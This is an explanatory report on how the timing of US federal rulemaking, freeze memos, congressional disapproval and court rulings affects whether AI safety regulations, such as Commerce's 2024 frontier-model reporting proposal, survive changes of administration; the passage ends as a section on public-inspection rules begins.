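# How the timing of rulemaking affects whether US AI safety rules outlast elections

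## How a federal rule is made and what it takes for one to last

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to report quarterly to the government on planned training runs, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests (Federal Register, 2024). The comment period closed on October 11, 25 days before voters elected a president from the other party. Commerce never issued a final rule, so the requirement never took effect. Many other federal rules last much longer. The Code of Federal Regulations, which gathers the general rules in force, ran to 190,627 pages in 2023, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, an annual survey from a free-market think tank (Crews, 2026), and much of that text has outlasted several presidents. Procedure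 and timing explain much of why some rules last and others don't.

A rule is a requirement with the force of law that a federal agency issues under powers Congress gave it. Agencies issue far more rules than Congress passes laws, with 2,441 rules and 68 laws in 2025 (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*). The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic steps for making rules. Most rules go through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a draft, the public responds, and the agency publishes a final version that addresses the responses.

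### From statute to proposed rule

An agency can act only within powers that Congress has granted, as the Office of the Federal Register explains in *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), though a president can also delegate to an agency powers that Congress gave the presidency. Some statutes order a rule by a set date. More often, the agency reviews its area of responsibility and sets its own priorities. An agency may rely on a very old grant of power, so this step has no usual length. Commerce, for example, based its AI reporting proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950.

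Drafting comes next, and it is the hardest part to time. Staff gather data, choose between options, and write the rule and a preamble that explains it. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examines this phase most closely, following 16 rules from start to finish. Officials told GAO that early work has no definite length and sometimes begins years before the official start. For most of the 16 rules, preparing the proposal took at least as long as turning it into a final rule.

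If a rule requires companies to hand over information, the agency must also estimate the paperwork at this stage and get White House permission to collect the information. Since early 2025, an executive order has required agencies to eliminate ten existing rules for each new one.

If the draft counts as "significant", it then goes to the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). A rule is significant if it has an economic effect of at least $100 million, conflicts with another agency's work, changes benefit or loan programs, or raises a novel legal or policy issue (Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, EELP, 2025). Commerce classed its AI reporting proposal as significant, and a rule on frontier models would very likely raise a novel issue. OIRA checks the draft against the law and the president's priorities and circulates it to other agencies. Of the 12 rules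 in the 2009 GAO study that went through OIRA, 10 were changed as a result, including four in which the text of the rule itself changed.

OIRA has 90 days to review a rule and may extend once by up to 30, according to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*. The average review took 78 days in 2025 and 81 in 2024, according to Crews's tables. Reviews can run past the 120-day maximum, and the average did in both 2013 (137 days) and 2014 (127 days). Until 2025, independent regulatory agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not have to submit rules at all. An executive order of February 2025 required them to, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the agencies the order added, has waited 70 days on average, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). An October 2025 memo, which Dobkin and colleagues describe,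 cut the maximum review for repeals to 28 days, or 14 where the agency considers the old rule unlawful on its face.

After OIRA clears the draft, the agency publishes it as a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. A proposed rule is not legally binding. The Regulatory Review's *Predicting Regulatory Delay* reports an average gap of 16.9 days between clearance and publication for 491 large rules from 2004 to 2014, and almost 46 days for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

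### From comments to a rule in force

Publishing a proposed rule opens the comment period, which normally lasts 30 to 60 days but can last 180 or more for complex rules. Commerce allowed 30 days for its AI reporting proposal.

The agency must then base its reasoning on the record of comments, data and expert opinion, not just on the number of letters for and against, and respond to the major criticisms in the final rule's preamble. It can go ahead with a small change, or one that follows naturally from its proposal, but a large change may require a second proposal and another comment period. Transportation Department officials told GAO that about a year and a half passes between the end of comments and the final rule. SEC officials said some of their rules go from proposal to final version within six months. Across the 16 rules, that interval ranged from about half a year to nearly five years.

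A significant rule now goes back to OIRA for a second review, under the same limits as the first. The agency then publishes the final rule and sends a copy to both houses of Congress and to GAO. Under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel a recent rule, the rule cannot take effect until the agency has sent those copies. The dates of these final steps matter because the next session of Congress can still cancel rules from the last stretch of the current session, known as the lookback window.

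A rule becomes law on its effective date, which is generally at least 30 days after publication, or at least 60 days for a "major" rule, usually one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. The 60 days run from publication or from Congress's receipt of the rule, whichever is later (GAO, *Federal Rulemaking*, 2026). Agencies get this wrong fairly often. When GAO checked economically significant rules in 2018, the most common breach of the Congressional Review Act was failing to give Congress the full 60 days, and the risk was high when the White House had finished its review within three months of the planned effective date.

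The compliance date is the day companies must start following the rule. It can be the same as the effective date or much later, and the agency sets it for each rule unless a statute does. A gap between the two dates gives companies time to build the systems the rule requires, but it also leaves a period when the rule is law and companies don't yet have to comply.

### How long the whole process takes

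Published estimates of the total time it takes to make a rule differ by a factor of almost four. The 16 rules in GAO's 2009 study took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* looked at 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 and found a median of 401 days, with 46 percent taking less than a year.

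Much of the gap comes from what each study measured. GAO counted from when the agency thought work had begun, and warned that its small sample did not represent all rules. Cato and Public Citizen counted from when the rule first appeared in the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of planned rules, which can be well after work begins. The six rules that took more than ten years hardly affect Cato's figure because it is a median, but they would raise an average. Cato also included 22 rules that skipped the proposal stage; without them, the median rises to 440 days.

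Anyone planning a particular rule will learn more from the responsible agency's average than from an overall figure. In GAO's sample, the SEC took just over one year on average to finish a rule, the Transportation Department just over three, the EPA five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration seven. Political priority also affects speed. Cato counted 61 major final rules between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012 under the Dodd-Frank financial reform and the Affordable Care Act, both passed in 2010. An administration that badly wants a rule can finish it well within one presidential term.

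Even an eager agency would have difficulty finishing a rule in less than roughly eight to ten months. Two OIRA reviews at the 2025 average of 78 days, two publication gaps of 17 days, a comment period of 30 to 60 days and a final wait of 30 to 60 days add up to between 250 and 310 days, not counting the time needed to write the proposal and read the comments. OIRA can review a favored rule faster, but an agency that publishes a proposal two months before an election still has little time to spare.

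### Interim final rules, guidance and executive orders

Agencies and presidents have quicker instruments, and people often confuse them with final rules.

An interim final rule takes effect before the agency considers public comments. The agency usually has to show "good cause", meaning that ordinary notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Some rules, including those on military or foreign affairs, are exempt from notice and comment, so the agency doesn't need to show good cause. GAO found that agencies issued 116 major interim final rules without a proposed rule between January 2013 and January 2025, many in response to the COVID-19 pandemic, and cited good cause for 82 of them.

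An agency issues guidance to tell the public how it reads a statute or an existing rule. Because guidance needs no comment period, it cannot impose new requirements.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. A president can use one to direct a department to write a rule, as President Biden did in October 2023 when he ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from AI developers, but the next president can revoke the order by signing another.

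A final rule is much harder to remove than a proposed one. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021) notes that the same procedures apply whether an agency is creating, amending or repealing a rule. To repeal a final rule already in effect, a new administration must therefore generally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. If the rule is only proposed, the new administration can just stop working on it.

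### Three tests of durability

Whether a rule lasts depends on three separate things. The rule has to stay in force, meaning that no court, Congress or agency has since suspended or cancelled it. The agency has to enforce it by checking whether companies comply and acting when they do not. If the rule is cancelled, a future administration has to be legally able to issue it again.

Suppose an agency requires AI developers to report any theft of model weights within three days. If the agency's leadership under a new president keeps the rule on the books but tells staff to open no cases, the rule is still in force but nobody is enforcing it. A later administration could resume enforcement immediately without changing the rule. If a court instead strikes the rule down because the agency cut the comment period short, the rule is no longer in force, but the agency can run the comment period properly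 and issue it again. If Congress cancels the rule under the CRA, the rule is also gone, and the law bars the agency from issuing another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new statute allowing it.

So the same rule can be dormant, lost for a couple of years or lost indefinitely, depending on how its opponents remove it. The methods they can use depend on the rule's stage. Ballotpedia's *Midnight rulemaking* lists those that new presidents and Congresses have used on rules issued late in a president's term: freezes on publication, withdrawal of unpublished rules, suspended effective dates and disapproval by Congress. The table adds the ways of undoing older rules and shows which methods apply at each stage.

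| Stage of the rule | Ways of undoing it |
|---|---|
| Draft inside the agency or at OIRA | Abandonment by the agency; return by OIRA; freeze memo |
| Proposed rule, no final version yet | Withdrawal; freeze memo; inaction |
| Final rule, not yet published | Withdrawal; freeze memo |
| Published, effective date still ahead | Delay under a freeze memo; disapproval by Congress; loss in court; repeal |
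| In effect, compliance date still ahead | Delay of the compliance date; disapproval by Congress, if the rule is recent enough; loss in court; repeal |
| In effect, companies must comply | Non-enforcement; repeal; loss in court; disapproval by Congress, if the rule is recent enough |
| Cancelled by Congress | Reissue ban |

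## Midnight rules and how they fare

Agencies publish far more large rules in the last months of a presidency than in the same months of other years. A new president and Congress have more ways to undo these late rules, known as midnight rules, than earlier ones. Researchers disagree about which dates define a midnight rule, and their choice affects what they find.

### Which rules count

A midnight rule, narrowly defined, is one that an agency finalizes in the roughly 11 weeks between election day and the inauguration of a president from the other party. Revesz (2025), in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, excludes re-elected presidents because they can finish the same rules in their new term. The free-market Mercatus Center's *Midnight Regulations FAQ* uses the same dates but does not require a change of party, because regulatory activity rises somewhat even after a re-election.

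GAO starts its count earlier, on September 23, and covers rules published in the last 120 days of a term, through January 20. This includes the six weeks before election day, when an administration may already fear losing. GAO compares these rules with those published in the same 120 days of other years. It counts only executive agencies' rules and looks most closely at economically significant ones, broadly those with an annual effect of $100 million or more.

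Balla, Carrigan and colleagues, in *In the Midnight Hour* (2025), also consider when the agency proposed the rule, since that is when it decides how much time to give the public. Their definition adds two groups:

- "Potential" midnight rules are those that an agency proposed on or after June 1 of an election year and then finalized in the month before the election, in the month after the inauguration, or never.
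- "Unconventional" midnight rules are those that an agency proposed before the last two years of a presidential term and finalized between election day and a change of party. One example is a 2021 EPA rule that limited the agency's use of studies whose underlying data are not public.

A 1992 trucking proposal and Commerce's September 2024 AI reporting proposal both fit the "potential" group, but the narrow definition misses them because neither became final. Transportation Secretary Andrew Card proposed loosening the limits on truck drivers' hours in August 1992, and the Clinton administration scrapped the idea two weeks after taking office (O'Connell 2007, *Political Cycles of Rulemaking*).

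| Definition | What it counts | A rule it catches | A rule it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Final rules from election day to inauguration, when the party changes | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | AI reporting proposal, never finalized |
| GAO's window | Final rules from executive agencies, September 23 to January 20 | Large rules from the six weeks before the 2020 election | EPA's power plant emissions rule, May 2024 |
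| "Potential" | Rules proposed from June 1 of an election year and finalized just outside the narrow window, or never | AI reporting proposal | EPA's rule on scientific studies, 2021 |
| "Unconventional" | Rules proposed before a term's last two years and finalized in the narrow window | EPA's rule on scientific studies, 2021 | AI Diffusion Rule, issued without a proposal |

None of these definitions covers the biggest recent rush of rules. In April 2024, OIRA finished reviewing 81 significant final rules, more than three times as many as in the last April of the Bush, Obama or Trump administrations. It finished four in May. Revesz, who ran OIRA at the time, describes this as a deliberate effort to protect the Biden administration's priorities from the next Congress. Analysts at George Washington University, interviewed in Federal News Network's *How much of Biden’s regulatory agenda will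 survive under Trump?*, called it the highest monthly spike in data going back to Reagan. The motive was the usual one for midnight rules, but all 81 were published by May 20, more than five months before the election.

### How large the rush is

Estimates of the increase run from 7 percent to nearly 300 percent, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

Jay Cochran's Mercatus paper *The Cinderella Constraint* found, in data going back to 1948, that the Federal Register ran about 17 percent more pages in the quarter after a presidential election than in the same quarter of other years. Page counts are a crude measure of rulemaking because the Register also prints notices and proposals, and a long preamble adds as many pages as a long rule. Another Mercatus paper, *Empirical Tests for Midnight Regulations and Their Effect on OIRA Review Time*, counts the economically significant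 rules sent to OIRA each month and finds a midnight increase of only about 7 percent. But a rule that reaches OIRA in September and is published in December doesn't count as a midnight submission, so this method probably understates the rush to publish.

O'Connell built a dataset covering 1983 to 2003 from the reports that agencies file twice a year in the Unified Agenda. Agencies generally completed more rules in the final quarter of each administration. Completions could also rise after a change in Congress. Cabinet departments as a group finished more actions after the 1994 election, when Democrats lost both houses, than in Clinton's last quarter. These figures depend on what agencies chose to report.

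GAO's comparison is the most useful because it covers the same days in different years, which accounts for large rules that agencies publish every fall, such as Medicare payment rates. In 2018 GAO examined all 527 economically significant rules from its 120-day windows since 1996. It found that agencies under Clinton, Bush and Obama published about 2.5 times as many of these rules in the administration's last 120 days as in the same period of other years. GAO's 2023 update found that agencies under Trump published three times as many, or 2.6 times as many without 11 rules on COVID-19.

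| Outgoing president | Large rules, same 120 days, average of three earlier years | Large rules, last 120 days | Weekly rate before and after election day | Share with a prior proposal, last 120 days (other years) | Median OIRA review, last 120 days (other years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 16 | 45 | 2.0, then 3.0 | 78% (65%) | 24 days (6) |
| Bush | 19 | 56 | 3.5, then 3.2 | 79% (60%) | 27 days (11) |
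| Obama | 27 | 55 | 2.5, then 3.6 | 82% (74%) | 60 days (24) |
| Trump, first term | 21 | 67 | 2.0, then 5.0 | 64% (77%) | 22 days (36) |

Other counts also show a large increase. *Measuring the Obama Administration's Historic Midnight Surge*, by Sofie Miller and Daniel Pérez of George Washington University in The Regulatory Review, reports 41 economically significant rules between November 1, 2016 and January 19, 2017. The administration issued 13 to 14 a month, about three times its normal rate and more than the 12 a month Miller and Pérez had forecast.

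The rate of rulemaking jumped even more sharply after election day 2020. *An Update on Trump Midnight Regulations as the Biden “Day” Breaks* (2021), from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, counts 138 final rules that completed review in the 77 days after the election, or 1.8 a day, up from 0.5 a day before it. But agencies under Clinton and Obama both reached 1.9 a day at the end of those presidencies. Trump's increase was so large mainly because his administration had issued few rules earlier, under an order that told agencies to find two old rules to eliminate for each new one.

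Executive agencies account for the whole end-of-term increase in rulemaking, according to *The Final Countdown* (Miller and Pérez 2016), a forecast published before that year's election. Independent agencies, whose members serve staggered terms that outlast a president, show no significant rise. A frontier AI rule from the Commerce Department would therefore face the usual end-of-term pressure, while one from an independent commission might not.

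### The attempt to stop the rush in 2008

In May 2008 President George W. Bush's chief of staff, Joshua Bolten, sent agencies a memo asking them to avoid the end-of-term rush of rulemaking that had occurred under earlier administrations. Agencies had until June 1 to propose any rule they wanted to finish and until November 1, three days before the election, to finish it. A major rule published on November 1 can take effect around the end of December, before the president leaves office.

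In 2008, agencies finished rules earlier than usual, but they did not finish fewer. Of the four presidents GAO studied, Bush was the only one whose weekly rate of rules fell after election day. In Revesz's monthly figures, OIRA's busiest month in 2008 was October, with 57 final rules, while in Obama's and Trump's last years it was December, with 71 and 61. OIRA cleared 28 percent of Bush's last-year rules after the start of November, compared with 38 percent for Obama and 37 percent for Trump. But Bush's last-year total was 356, about the same as Obama's 350 and Trump's 371, and the number of large rules in his final 120 days was still three times the earlier average.

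Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA at the time, recalled broad support at first and then strong objections from career staff as well as political appointees, according to Miller and Pérez. Many had worked on their rules for years and did not want to train a new set of bosses before finishing. That incentive exists under both parties, and a White House order can't easily remove it.

Biden's spring push shifted the timing of rules more than Bolten's memo did. OIRA cleared 25 percent of Biden's final-year rules after the start of November. Even so, it cleared 47 rules in December 2024, more than twice as many as in December 2023.

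### Whether late rules get weaker review

The answer depends on which part of the process one looks at.

The strongest evidence against midnight rules concerns the quality of their economic analysis. Miller and Pérez cite work by Patrick McLaughlin and Jerry Ellig that scored the analyses agencies publish with their rules. Rules reviewed in the midnight period scored among the lowest, and shorter OIRA reviews were associated with poorer analysis. Balla and colleagues, who defend midnight rules on other grounds, accept this finding.

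Findings conflict on whether OIRA reviews rules faster at the end of an administration. The Mercatus paper on review times estimates that each additional economically significant rule shortens the average review of all rules by about half a day, and a 2011 article by McLaughlin put the figure at two-thirds of a day. If the half-day estimate held for a surge of 20 rules, the average review would be ten days shorter. GAO, however, found longer median reviews in the last months of Clinton, Bush and Obama, and shorter ones only under Trump. Both results could be right, because the mix of rules changes. In ordinary years, a large share of big fall rules only set payment rates, and OIRA probably clears those quickly. Rules that only transfer money made up 32 percent of Obama's large rules in other years but 9 percent in his final 120 days. GAO also warns that a longer review is not necessarily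 a better one.

The evidence is weaker for critics' claim that agencies shut out the public. GAO found that large rules issued in the last months of the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations were more likely than usual to have gone through a proposal first. Trump's were less likely than usual (64 percent against 77 percent), though the 64 percent rises to 71 percent without the pandemic rules.

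Balla and colleagues read every Federal Register document for 924 rules that OIRA had reviewed around the four changes of presidential party between 2000 and 2021. They recorded the length of each comment period, whether the agency extended it, and whether the agency held a public hearing or meeting. Midnight rules in the narrow sense had an average comment period of 85 days, against 79 for other rules, a difference that is not statistically significant. Agencies extended the comment period for 25 percent of these midnight rules and 16 percent of other rules. "Unconventional" midnight rules had an average of 139 days, against 78 for other rules, and agencies extended the period for 43 percent of them, against 18 percent.

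"Potential" midnight rules had 72 days compared with 82, again not a significant difference. But the data included only about 45 of these rules, so the study could easily miss a modest shortfall. It also leaves out interim final rules, which skip advance comment, and it measures people's opportunity to comment, not whether agencies listened.

### How many survive

Very little research follows midnight rules after the handover. Miller and Pérez write that the "vast majority" survive, relying on a 2005 law review article by Jason Loring and Liam Roth about rules left by two earlier outgoing administrations. That article predates most of the tools new presidents now use. Before 2017, Congress had used the Congressional Review Act to cancel only one rule.

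These tools have since become routine. Trump signed 14 resolutions cancelling Obama-era rules, and Biden signed three cancelling Trump-era rules, according to *Presidential Transitions* (Davis Noll and Revesz, 2022). Both administrations also suspended inherited rules and asked courts to put pending cases on hold. Febrizio and Liu tracked suspensions under four presidents and found that Republicans have used them more often than Democrats this century, even after adjusting for the number of midnight rules.

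From June 2016 to the inauguration, OIRA cleared about 266 significant final rules. Even if all 14 of the rules Congress cancelled came from that group, Congress removed about 5 percent of it. Suspensions, withdrawals, later repeals and court losses would raise the share of rules lost, but nobody has published a full count.

Overall survival rates also count routine and contested rules alike. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) cites a 2012 finding by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, that many midnight rules were "relatively routine matters". A new president has little reason to fight those, but contested rules fare worse. Febrizio (2022) found that new administrations withdrew few of their predecessors' unpublished rules, but that the withdrawals blocked significant ones. Among Clinton's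 late rules, the Bush administration kept the new efficiency standards for washing machines, but Congress cancelled the workplace ergonomics rule. So a high survival rate across all midnight rules doesn't show that a frontier AI rule would be likely to survive if the incoming party opposed it.

### Whether a lame-duck administration should issue rules

Critics of midnight rules argue that voters have just rejected the outgoing party's policies, that agencies rush the work, and that the new rules bind the officials voters chose instead.

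The Constitution gives a president full powers until noon on January 20, but critics argue that an administration voters have rejected lacks a mandate to issue midnight rules. That charge fits 2008, 2020 and 2024 better than 2000 and 2016, when the outgoing president could not run again and his party's candidate won the popular vote but lost the presidency. Voters also choose between candidates, not individual rules. The Administrative Conference found that most midnight rules came from work begun before the transition or from deadlines outside the agency's control.

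Critics also make a stronger version of this claim that does not depend on what voters thought. Officials in a departing administration will not face voters again, so an unpopular rule has few political consequences for them. This applies in part to every second-term president, though their party still has to run. It applies most clearly when an administration adopts a new policy after losing an election, without first proposing it, and least when the public has been commenting on a rule for two years.

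The claim about rushed work is partly true, as the scores for economic analysis show. But it is an objection to haste at any time of year, so it doesn't count against a careful rule issued in December. If a surge in submissions shortens reviews, it should also have done so in April 2024, more than six months before the election.

Every final rule binds the next administration until someone changes it, but a midnight rule does so less than most because a freeze memo can stop it before publication and Congress can cancel it afterwards. Cancelling a rule, however, normally takes a president and both houses on the same side. The Congressional Research Service also reports a concern that a new administration may struggle to review many late rules while it is still filling its own posts. Without help from Congress, undoing a rule already in force takes a full new rulemaking.

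### The arsenic standard

The Clinton administration's limit on arsenic in drinking water is a good test of these claims. De Rugy's *The Midnight Regulation Phenomenon* lists it among that administration's midnight rules, and it became one of the most disputed.

The old arsenic limit, 50 parts per billion, dated from 1942. In 1996 Congress ordered EPA to propose a new one by January 2000 and finish it by January 2001, and Congress later moved the final deadline to June 2001. EPA proposed 5 parts per billion in June 2000 and settled on 10 after public comment. It completed the rule in the last days of Clinton's term, and the Federal Register published it on January 22, 2001, two days after the inauguration. Its publication date therefore puts it just outside the narrow definition of a midnight rule and in Balla and colleagues' "potential" group.

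In March 2001 the new EPA administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, suspended the arsenic standard for drinking water and ordered fresh reviews of the health risks, costs and benefits. In July the House voted to stop the agency from weakening it. In September a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that EPA had, if anything, underestimated the cancer risk. At the end of October Whitman kept the limit of 10 parts per billion, and water systems had to meet it from January 2006.

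A Republican Congress ordered the new standard and Clinton was not on the ballot, so the claim that voters had rejected the policy does not fit well. Critics could fairly say that the extended deadline gave EPA five more months, enough to leave the decision to its new leadership, and that it chose not to. The evidence that EPA rushed is also mixed. Seven months from proposal to final rule is quick for EPA, and economists disputed whether the benefits justified the cost to small water systems, but the agency had studied the problem for years and changed its proposed standard after comments.

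The rule also did not constrain Whitman for long. The agency delayed it, reviewed the science again and could have proposed a different limit. It could not easily return to the old limit of 50, because the 1996 law still required a new one.

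## Regulatory freeze memos

Whitman could hold back the arsenic standard in 2001 because it had appeared in the Federal Register but had not yet taken effect. On inauguration day, the White House had told agencies to postpone such rules, stop sending new ones to the Federal Register, and withdraw any still waiting to be published there. Every new president since then has issued a similar order, known as a freeze memo. The practice dates to at least 1981, under Ronald Reagan, according to the National Law Review's *Humane Society v. U.S. Department of Agriculture*.

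A freeze memo needs no vote in Congress and no public comment, so it is usually the first threat a late rule meets.

### What a freeze memo orders

The instruction for each rule depends on how far the rule has got by noon on January 20.

If an agency has not yet sent a rule to the Office of the Federal Register, it must hold the rule until an official chosen by the new president approves it. The hold covers proposals and early notices as well as final rules. Commerce's AI reporting rule was still a proposal in January 2025, so it could not advance without the new leadership's approval.

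If the Office of the Federal Register (OFR) has received a rule but not published it, the memo tells the agency to withdraw it. OFR first processes a rule in confidence, then posts a copy for "public inspection", typically the day before publication, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Court Decision Extends the Period for Issuing Midnight Rules*. An agency can freely withdraw a rule during the confidential stage, but a 2022 court decision made withdrawal much harder once OFR has posted the copy.

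If a rule has been published but is not yet in effect, the memo tells the agency to postpone the effective date by 60 days, or to consider doing so, while new officials review it. Major rules have a 60-day wait between publication and taking effect, so one published after about November 21 can still be postponed on inauguration day. Ordinary rules have a 30-day wait, which moves the cutoff to about December 21.

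The memo does not cover rules that have taken effect. The AI Diffusion Rule was already in effect in January 2025, although companies did not have to comply until May 15. The law firm Wiley suggested in *Taking Stock of the Trump Administration’s Regulatory Freeze* (2025) that the freeze might postpone that date, depending on how officials read the memo. But the memo mentions only effective dates, so the case for applying it to compliance dates is weak.

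### How the five memos differ

White House chiefs of staff signed the first four regulatory freeze memos of this century: Card (2001), *Regulatory Review Plan*, for George W. Bush; Emanuel (2009), *Regulatory Review*, for Barack Obama; Priebus (2017), *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review*, for Donald Trump; and Klain (2021), *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review*, for Joe Biden. Trump signed the fifth himself, *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (Federal Register, 2025).

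| Memo | 60-day delay of published rules | Public comment on delayed rules | Rules with a deadline set by Congress or a court | Other grounds for exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card, 2001 | Ordered, on top of the rule's own date | None | Exempt | Emergencies, health and safety |
| Emanuel, 2009 | Optional, on top of the rule's own date | Required for 30 days if the agency delays the rule | Exempt | Health, safety, environment, finance, national security, other |
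| Priebus, 2017 | Ordered where the law permits, counted from the memo's date | Suggested for delays beyond 60 days | Exempt | Health, safety, finance, national security, other |
| Klain, 2021 | Optional, counted from the memo's date | Suggested, for 30 days | Exempt | Health, safety, environment, finance, national security, other |
| Trump, 2025 | Optional, counted from the memo's date | Suggested, no set length | Exempt only if the White House budget director agrees | Emergencies and other urgent circumstances |

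The Obama administration took the most cautious approach. The day after Emanuel's memo, budget director Peter Orszag sent agencies instructions for applying it. *Implementation of Memorandum Concerning Regulatory Review* (Orszag, 2009) gave agencies eight questions to ask about each rule, such as whether the earlier process had been open, whether objections had received a fair hearing and whether the record supported the result. A rule that passed could take effect on time. If a rule failed, the agency was to take comment on both the rule and the proposed delay, and consult Justice Department lawyers before postponing it. Orszag ruled out indefinite delays. He also pointed to a separate power in the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets an agency postpone a rule while a court reviews it, "where justice so requires".

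Since 2017, the memos have counted the 60-day delay from January 20, so it ends on March 21 and doesn't postpone rules due to take effect after that date. Wiley's lawyers wrote that a Justice Department rule on bulk transfers of personal data, due to take effect on April 8, 2025, could face a delay of at least 60 days. Under the memo's wording, however, the first postponement would have ended 18 days before the rule was due. The memo lets agencies consider further delays, but those need a separate justification. Agencies haven't always followed the wording. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) added 60 days to a rule's original effective date of January 27, which took the delay a week past March 21.

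The first four memos automatically exempted from the freeze any rule that Congress had ordered by a set date. The 2025 memo lists deadlines only as a reason the budget director may grant an exemption. If a future president copies that text, a deadline in an AI statute will not guarantee the resulting rule an exemption.

The memos have also come to cover more documents. Since 2017 they have included guidance, and since 2021 they have covered rules that an agency issued "in any manner", so an agency can't avoid the freeze by posting a rule on its own website. The last two memos also warn that the White House may extend the freeze to earlier actions that frustrate its purpose.

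None of the five memos makes clear whether it covers independent agencies. Card invited them to take part voluntarily, and the 2025 memo addresses "executive departments and agencies" without defining the term. A new chair can choose to follow the memo. Four days after the 2025 inauguration, the Federal Communications Commission had cleared every item from its list of pending votes, probably because of the freeze, according to *Taking Stock of the Trump Administration's Regulatory Freeze*.

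### How many rules the memos delayed

GAO's *Regulatory Review* (2002) gives the most detailed count, based on a year of tracking the rules that the Card memo covered. GAO found 371 final rules that had been published but were not yet in effect on January 20, 2001. Agencies delayed 90 of them, about a quarter.

By January 2002, 75 of the 90 delayed rules had taken effect, 67 of them after a single delay of 60 days or less. Agencies had withdrawn four rules, three of which they replaced with new versions, and had altered nine others. GAO warned that it might have missed some later changes, because agencies sometimes use different identifiers for related rules.

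The overall figures understate the risk to a disputed rule because they include routine rules, such as aircraft safety directives and drawbridge schedules, that Bush officials had agreed early on to let through. The Transportation Department accounted for 117 of the 281 rules that agencies did not delay, and the Federal Communications Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the SEC, which did not have to take part, accounted for another 30. A few delays had nothing to do with the memo. The Agriculture Department, for example, put off its national organic food standards because it had sent them to Congress late.

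The 15 rules still not in effect after a year included some of the most contested of the period, such as the arsenic standard, efficiency standards for air conditioners, limits on diesel exhaust in mines, and a ban on logging and road building in undeveloped parts of national forests. The forest rule shows how a short delay can help a rule's opponents. The Forest Service moved the rule's effective date from March 13 to May 12, 2001. On May 10 a federal judge in Idaho blocked it, finding that the public had not had enough time to comment.

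New officials also let some big rules through. Bush appointees reviewed EPA's limit on sulfur in diesel fuel, published two days before the inauguration, and let it take effect on schedule in March 2001.

A withdrawn rule never appears in print. The Bush administration withdrew 124 regulations from the Office of the Federal Register's publication queue in 2001, 40 of them final rules, according to a Harvard Law Review comment, *D.C. Circuit Holds Rules Are Final When Made Available for Public Inspection* (2023). The comment also cites a press report that the Trump administration withdrew 23 rules in 2017.

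### What courts say about delays

Agencies took no public comment before any of the first delays of rules' effective dates in 2001. They usually argued that changing a date was procedural, or that they had good cause to skip comment because the effective date was so close. Courts have since rejected the good-cause argument in two cases that began with freeze memos.

*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, arose from efficiency standards for air conditioners. The Energy Department published the standards on January 22, 2001, raising the minimum efficiency rating of new central air conditioners from 10 to 13 starting in 2006. On February 2 the department cited the Card memo and moved the effective date from February 21 to April 23. In April it suspended the standards indefinitely, and in 2002 it replaced them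 with a minimum rating of 12.

The court struck down all three steps. Congress had barred the department from weakening an efficiency standard, and the court held that this bar applied from the day of publication, even if the effective date changed. Otherwise the department could escape the ban by suspending each new standard forever. The court also held that the delays broke the Administrative Procedure Act because the department had skipped public comment, and a deadline it had brought on itself did not count as an emergency that would excuse this.

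The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, similarly held in *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017) that delaying a rule's effective date is "tantamount to amending or revoking a rule". The case concerned EPA's pause of a rule on methane leaks. An agency that has decided to reconsider a rule therefore cannot automatically suspend it in the meantime.

The Second Circuit applied this reasoning in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2018) to the rule that NHTSA had delayed by 60 days. The rule raised the penalty for missing fuel economy standards from $5.50 to $14 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon. NHTSA delayed it by another 90 days, then 14 more, and suspended it indefinitely in July 2017. Automakers had estimated that the increase could cost them $1 billion a year.

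The court threw out the indefinite suspension because Congress had ordered agencies to update their penalties by a fixed date, which left NHTSA no room to wait, and because NHTSA had skipped public comment without good cause. NHTSA claimed that the effective date was imminent, but that was only because its own third delay was about to run out. Asking for comments at the same time as the suspension did not fix this, since the agency had already acted.

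These rulings would give a frontier AI rule limited protection. In both Second Circuit cases, the court relied partly on statutes that left the agency unusually little discretion. Defenders of an AI rule issued under a broad grant of power, such as the Defense Production Act, would probably have only the procedural argument, which stops an agency from delaying a rule without public comment but not from taking comment and then delaying it.

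Slow litigation also helps the agency, because a single 60-day delay will often expire before a court can decide whether it was legal. The Second Circuit ruled almost three years after the Energy Department's first delay and about 15 months after NHTSA's.

To sue in federal court, challengers must also show a concrete injury, as people who breathe exhaust fumes could in the fuel economy case. It is less clear who could show one if Commerce delayed a rule requiring AI developers to report to the government. A developer spared the paperwork would have no reason to sue, and an outside group would have to show that the missing reports harmed it directly.

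### Rules on public inspection

Until 2022, new administrations assumed they could withdraw any rule the Federal Register had not yet printed. The D.C. Circuit's *Humane Society of the United States v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2022) changed that for rules already on public inspection.

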